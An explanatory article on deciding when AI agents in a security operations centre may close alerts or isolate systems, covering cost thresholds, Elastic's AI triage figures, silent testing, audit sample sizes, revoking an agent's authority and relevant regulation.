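The most important assumption is that the software's probabilities match reality. If the software reports a 50% chance of an attack on the payment server, but only a quarter of such warnings turn out to be attacks, it will shut down a server it should leave running. Each shutdown has an expected cost of $300,000, compared with $150,000 for doing nothing. The formula can't reveal this error, so a team has to collect many warnings with similar scores and count how many were real.

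*W* and *M* are guesses too, but a rough guess is often good enough. If missing an attack on the laptop costs $10,000 instead of $50,000, the threshold is about 5%, and if it costs $500,000, the threshold is 0.1%. An alert with a 20% chance of being an attack is above the threshold in every case. A rough guess may not be enough for the server, where the threshold is 57% if *M* is half the original estimate and 25% if it is double. When the chance of an attack falls between those two figures, the right choice depends on *M*, which nobody knows well, and that is a good reason to involve a person.

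The formula also treats each decision separately. Isolating one laptop costs $500, but isolating 200 on payday could stop the company from paying its staff, and the help desk couldn't release them all quickly. A cap on actions per hour deals with this better than a higher threshold. An attacker can also plant evidence to raise or lower the probability, so the most disruptive actions need protection that doesn't depend on it.

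### A study of confidence scores and unequal costs

In January 2026, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* applied the same formula to escalating alerts. The researchers assumed a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or 9.1%. They ran two conventional classifiers, logistic regression and a random forest, on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network traffic, and compared three rules for escalating an alert.

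The default rule escalates at a score of 50%. A stricter rule, at 70%, imitates an analyst who trusts the raw score and escalates only when it is high. The cost-based rule first corrects the scores to better match how often attacks occur, then escalates at 9.1%. The last column of the table counts a false alarm as 1 and a missed attack as 10.

| Classifier | Rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
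|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | 9.1%, corrected scores | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | 9.1%, corrected scores | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The cost-based rule reduced the total cost to about a sixth with logistic regression and a fifteenth with the random forest. This is a reason to be wary of software that leaves its cut-off at 50%, since that setting makes sense only when both kinds of mistake cost the same.

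The experiment used fixed rules in place of analysts, although the paper presents the result as evidence about how a screen should display confidence. The researchers also evaluated the rules with the same ten-to-one ratio they had used to set the threshold, so the cost-based rule was almost certain to perform best once the corrected scores were reasonably accurate. The claim that misleading confidence substantially increases missed attacks holds for logistic regression, but with the random forest, the 70% rule missed only 109 more attacks than the default and had a slightly lower total cost.

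The design also has a safety rule that escalates any alert with a corrected score between 45% and 55%, because the classifier is unsure about it. This rule can't have changed any decisions, since the 9.1% threshold already escalates all those alerts. The improvement must come from the lower threshold and the corrected scores, which the study doesn't test separately.

Attacks also make up more than half of the records in the standard UNSW-NB15 test set. In a SOC where one alert in 10,000 comes from an attack, a classifier with the same error rates would raise far more false alarms for each attack it caught. The cost-based rule still did best when the researchers varied the cost ratio between 5:1 and 20:1, but they didn't vary how common attacks were.

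### How Elastic let AI close 12% of cases

Teams that use language models also have to work out what a confidence score means. The software company Elastic decided to let AI close 12% of the cases in its own SOC without an analyst. According to *Articles by Maggie Musquez*, Elastic measured the accuracy of its AI triage at every confidence level with a database query that other teams can run on their own cases.

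Checking scores against results in this way is better than accepting a vendor's default. AgileBlue, a security vendor, waits ten minutes and then automatically closes any case that its AI rates as benign with a confidence of at least 80 out of 100. If a score of 80 meant an 80% chance that a case was harmless, one in five cases with that score would be an attack. The true share is almost certainly much lower, because attacks are rare, but you can't tell what it is from the score alone.

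Elastic explained in August 2026 that it measures accuracy by comparing the AI's verdict with the reason the analyst selects when closing the case. The two matched about 60% of the time at first and 92% after Elastic reworked the system. The company kept the same model but gave it more context, including instructions engineers had written for each detection rule. The model also received facts about the user, such as whether the person had just joined or was about to leave the company, and the reasons analysts had given for closing cases from the same rule over the past 30 days.

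Some of the rise from 60% to 92% may come from changes in the analysts' behavior rather than in the AI. When the AI's verdicts were often wrong, analysts stopped reading its summaries and largely reached their own conclusions. Once the verdicts improved, analysts began checking the summary and closing the case right away. Elastic also added a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct", which fills in the closure notes and closes the case from a phone. Disagreeing takes more work, and a tap on the button counts as evidence that the AI was right even if the analyst didn't look.

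The 92% also doesn't separate false alarms from missed attacks. About eight verdicts in every 100 differ from the analyst's, and any number of those eight could be missed attacks. Elastic's account of the 92% gives no separate miss rate. Accuracy at each confidence level has the same weakness unless the team counts the two kinds of mistake separately.

Elastic's use of past cases could also repeat mistakes. Its instructions tell the model to treat the analyst's verdict as the truth. Past verdicts give the model some of the local knowledge that the university's Companion lacked, such as the fact that 48 of the last 50 alerts from a rule were harmless. But if an analyst wrongly dismissed an alert about a real attack last week, the model will dismiss the same activity today because of that verdict.

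The 12% is also a share of cases, not of alerts. In another post, Elastic describes fixed queries that close obvious false positives before any AI agent investigates. So software probably handles a larger share of the original alerts without a person than the 12% suggests.

### Running the machine silently

In a fairer test, the agent works on the same live alerts as the analysts, but the team hides its verdicts until the analysts have decided. The team then compares the two sets of verdicts. Where they differ, a second analyst investigates the alert without knowing which verdict came from the machine.

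Elastic advises customers to run a visible version of this test. It suggests starting with notes and tags, comparing them with how analysts would handle the same alerts, and turning on automatic closing only once the team trusts the pattern. Automatic closing is off by default and applies only to false positives above a confidence level that the customer sets. The notes help analysts, but an analyst who reads them before deciding no longer gives an independent answer.

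A silent run shows how the machine treats harmless activity better than how it treats attacks, because few alerts come from attacks. A team with 100 alerts a day collects 9,000 in 90 days. If one alert in 10,000 comes from an attack, the team can expect about one attack alert in that time. It therefore has to stage attacks during the run and score them separately.

For containment, the software records what it would have isolated or locked, as Microsoft's audit mode does. The team then finds out what each computer was doing at that moment, so it can measure *W* instead of guessing.

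### Granting authority in steps

*I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* (Help Net Security, 2026), an opinion article from a vendor's point of view, says that most teams begin with an AI that investigates and makes recommendations for an analyst to approve. The system records every step. As the AI builds a record of correct conclusions on the alerts that take most of the analysts' time, the team lets it act within set boundaries.

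The article's example is Invisible Technologies, which cut its average investigation time by 95% and saved the work of more than six full-time employees a month. Those figures measure speed, and the article gives no count of attacks that the system missed. The alerts that take up most of an analyst's time tend to be frequent and harmless, so a system's good record on them is weak evidence of how it will handle rare and dangerous ones. A team should grant the system authority for each type of alert separately.

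PCQuest interviewed Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos, which runs detection and response for more than 60,000 customers. Software closes over half of that service's cases on its own. When one system's confidence is too low, others analyse the case, and unfamiliar techniques or unusual behaviour may go to a senior analyst. Bugal recommends reviewing completed investigations during the first 90 to 180 days. Sophos can apply what it learns from an attack on one customer to all the others, but a single company with 100 alerts a day won't see enough attacks in 180 days to judge the system by them.

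Bugal also describes a step between watching and shutting something down. The software takes a limited precaution, such as stopping a suspicious program from reaching other systems or preventing a user from opening new sessions, while analysts finish the investigation. Suppose that blocking new administrator sign-ins on the payment server costs $20,000 if there is no attack and prevents $300,000 of damage if there is one. Under the formula, the threshold is 20,000 / 320,000, or about 6%, compared with 40% for a shutdown. The software can act on much weaker evidence without taking the server offline.

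A team can extend the software's permission to isolate laptops in stages, by time of day as well as by group. The software might first need an analyst's approval, then act on its own at night, and finally at any hour. Before each stage, the team checks how many isolations were wrong and how long it took to release the laptops.

### What 300 clean closures prove

Once the machine closes cases alone, analysts no longer record verdicts on those cases. The team then stops updating the accuracy figures that justified automating closure, unless analysts still review a random sample of the closed cases.

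Suppose an analyst reviews 300 randomly chosen closures and finds no missed attacks. If 1% of all closures were missed attacks, a sample of 300 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The analyst therefore can't rule out a rate of about 1%, or 100 missed attacks in 10,000 closures. The rule of three is a statistical shortcut for this calculation. When a sample contains no errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three divided by the sample size.

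| Closures reviewed, none of them a missed attack | Rate the audit can't rule out | Missed attacks per 10,000 closures | Review time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 2,500 hours |

Few teams can spend 2,500 hours on an audit, and even that may not be enough. If one alert in 10,000 comes from an attack, an agent that dismissed every alert would have a 97% chance of passing a review of 300 closures. The table also assumes that reviewers recognise every missed attack they see. If they recognise only half, 300 clean closures can't rule out a rate as high as 2%.

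Reviewers who check closed cases only against the existing record will repeat its errors. The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026) reports that EDR software had already marked as "mitigated" 51% of the infected computers found in live scans. For some of the sampled cases, someone has to examine the computer itself.

Vuksan (2026) argues in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right* that fast verdicts need stronger evidence, using the 2023 breach of the phone-software company 3CX as an example. Intruders hid malware in the company's own signed program, and some customers took the resulting alerts for false positives because they trusted the supplier. An AI that dismissed those alerts would have agreed with the analysts, and an audit that week might have counted its decision as correct. Teams should therefore re-examine some of the alerts they had closed after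 a new attack becomes public.

Staged attacks give more information for the same effort. If an agent escalates all 300 alerts from a varied set of staged attacks, its miss rate on attacks of that kind is probably below 1%. If ten of 10,000 alerts came from real attacks of that kind, a 1% miss rate would mean about 0.1 missed on average. A review of 300 closures that finds no misses can't rule out 100. But a team can stage only attacks it has thought of, and 300 copies of one attack provide little more information than a single copy.

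Random reviews are still worth doing because they can reveal problems nobody thought to test for. A team can also review closures that are more likely to be wrong, such as those where the agent's searches found nothing or the alert concerned an administrator. It should count these separately, because a sample chosen for risk overstates the error rate of the rest.

Bugal adds that AI can't investigate evidence that nobody collected, and recommends testing whether systems still produce useful logs under heavy load and sending copies to storage that an attacker can't alter. The agent's own records also need to include the searches it ran and the results it got. Otherwise, an auditor can see that a closure was wrong but not why.

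### Taking authority back

Before a team gives an agent authority to act, it should write down what would make it take that authority back. Once the agent has saved analysts time for months, people will be reluctant to have them read the alerts it handles again. If the agent closes even one alert that turns out to be a real attack, that could be enough to return that type of alert to human review until the team knows the cause. Other triggers could be a wrongly isolated server, or a laptop that stayed offline for more than an hour because nobody could release it.

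Waiting for statistical proof that an agent has become worse would take too long. Suppose it misses three of 60 staged attacks in one quarter and nine of 60 in the next. The increase could be due to chance. But if the agent really has become worse, every week of waiting exposes the company to missed attacks, while unnecessary caution takes only some analysts' time. This difference in harm justifies a low threshold for withdrawing the agent's authority, just as it does for isolating a laptop.

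The team should return the agent to silent running after certain changes, even when its results look good. A new model, new instructions or new detection rules can all change its behaviour. If someone moves a log to another system, the agent's old searches may return nothing, and it may treat the empty results as a sign of safety. After every such change, the team can rerun its staged attacks and restore the agent's authority within a day if the scores have not dropped.

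A security team needs enough analysts to take over an agent's work. If an agent closes 90 of 100 daily alerts, and each would take an analyst ten minutes, turning it off adds 15 hours of work a day, enough for about two analysts. A team that has cut those two posts can't withdraw the agent's authority in practice, even if its written policy says it can.

### Official guidance and who is responsible

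Official guidance mostly leaves these limits to each organisation. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. According to MeriTalk, it describes risks and safeguards for the developers, vendors and operators of AI agents and recommends caution. Like the 2025 Australian guidance on playbook software, it is not legally binding.

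The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised its incident response guide in April 2025. The guide, which is also voluntary, advises organisations to record what they do during an investigation and to protect those records from tampering. It allows for containment by software as well as by people. It also notes that an organisation's leaders may hold the authority for high-impact steps such as shutting down a critical service. Shutting down the payment server is such a step, and a security team that lets software do it should have its leaders' agreement in writing.

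The EU's AI Act goes further, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Their makers must build in automatic logging and let a person override or stop the system. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and keep the logs for at least six months. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Most SOC tools probably fall outside these rules because, although the high-risk category includes safety components of critical infrastructure, the Act's introductory text excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so companies need to check when each one takes effect.

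Another EU law, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, deals with responsibility more directly. The management of an organisation it covers must approve and oversee the organisation's security measures, and can be held liable if the organisation breaks the directive's security rules. Managers therefore can't assume that responsibility for an automated lockout passes to the vendor or the analyst on duty.

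Product design can still make it unclear who made a decision. *Elastic puts AI agents to work on the SOC alert backlog* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a product with three levels of autonomy that records an action as the analyst's own decision if the analyst approves it. This record is fair if the analyst had time to examine the evidence. An analyst with 72 seconds for each recommendation may be held responsible for a choice that the software effectively made. The log should keep the machine's recommendation separate from the approval, and show how long the analyst had the case open and which manager set the threshold.
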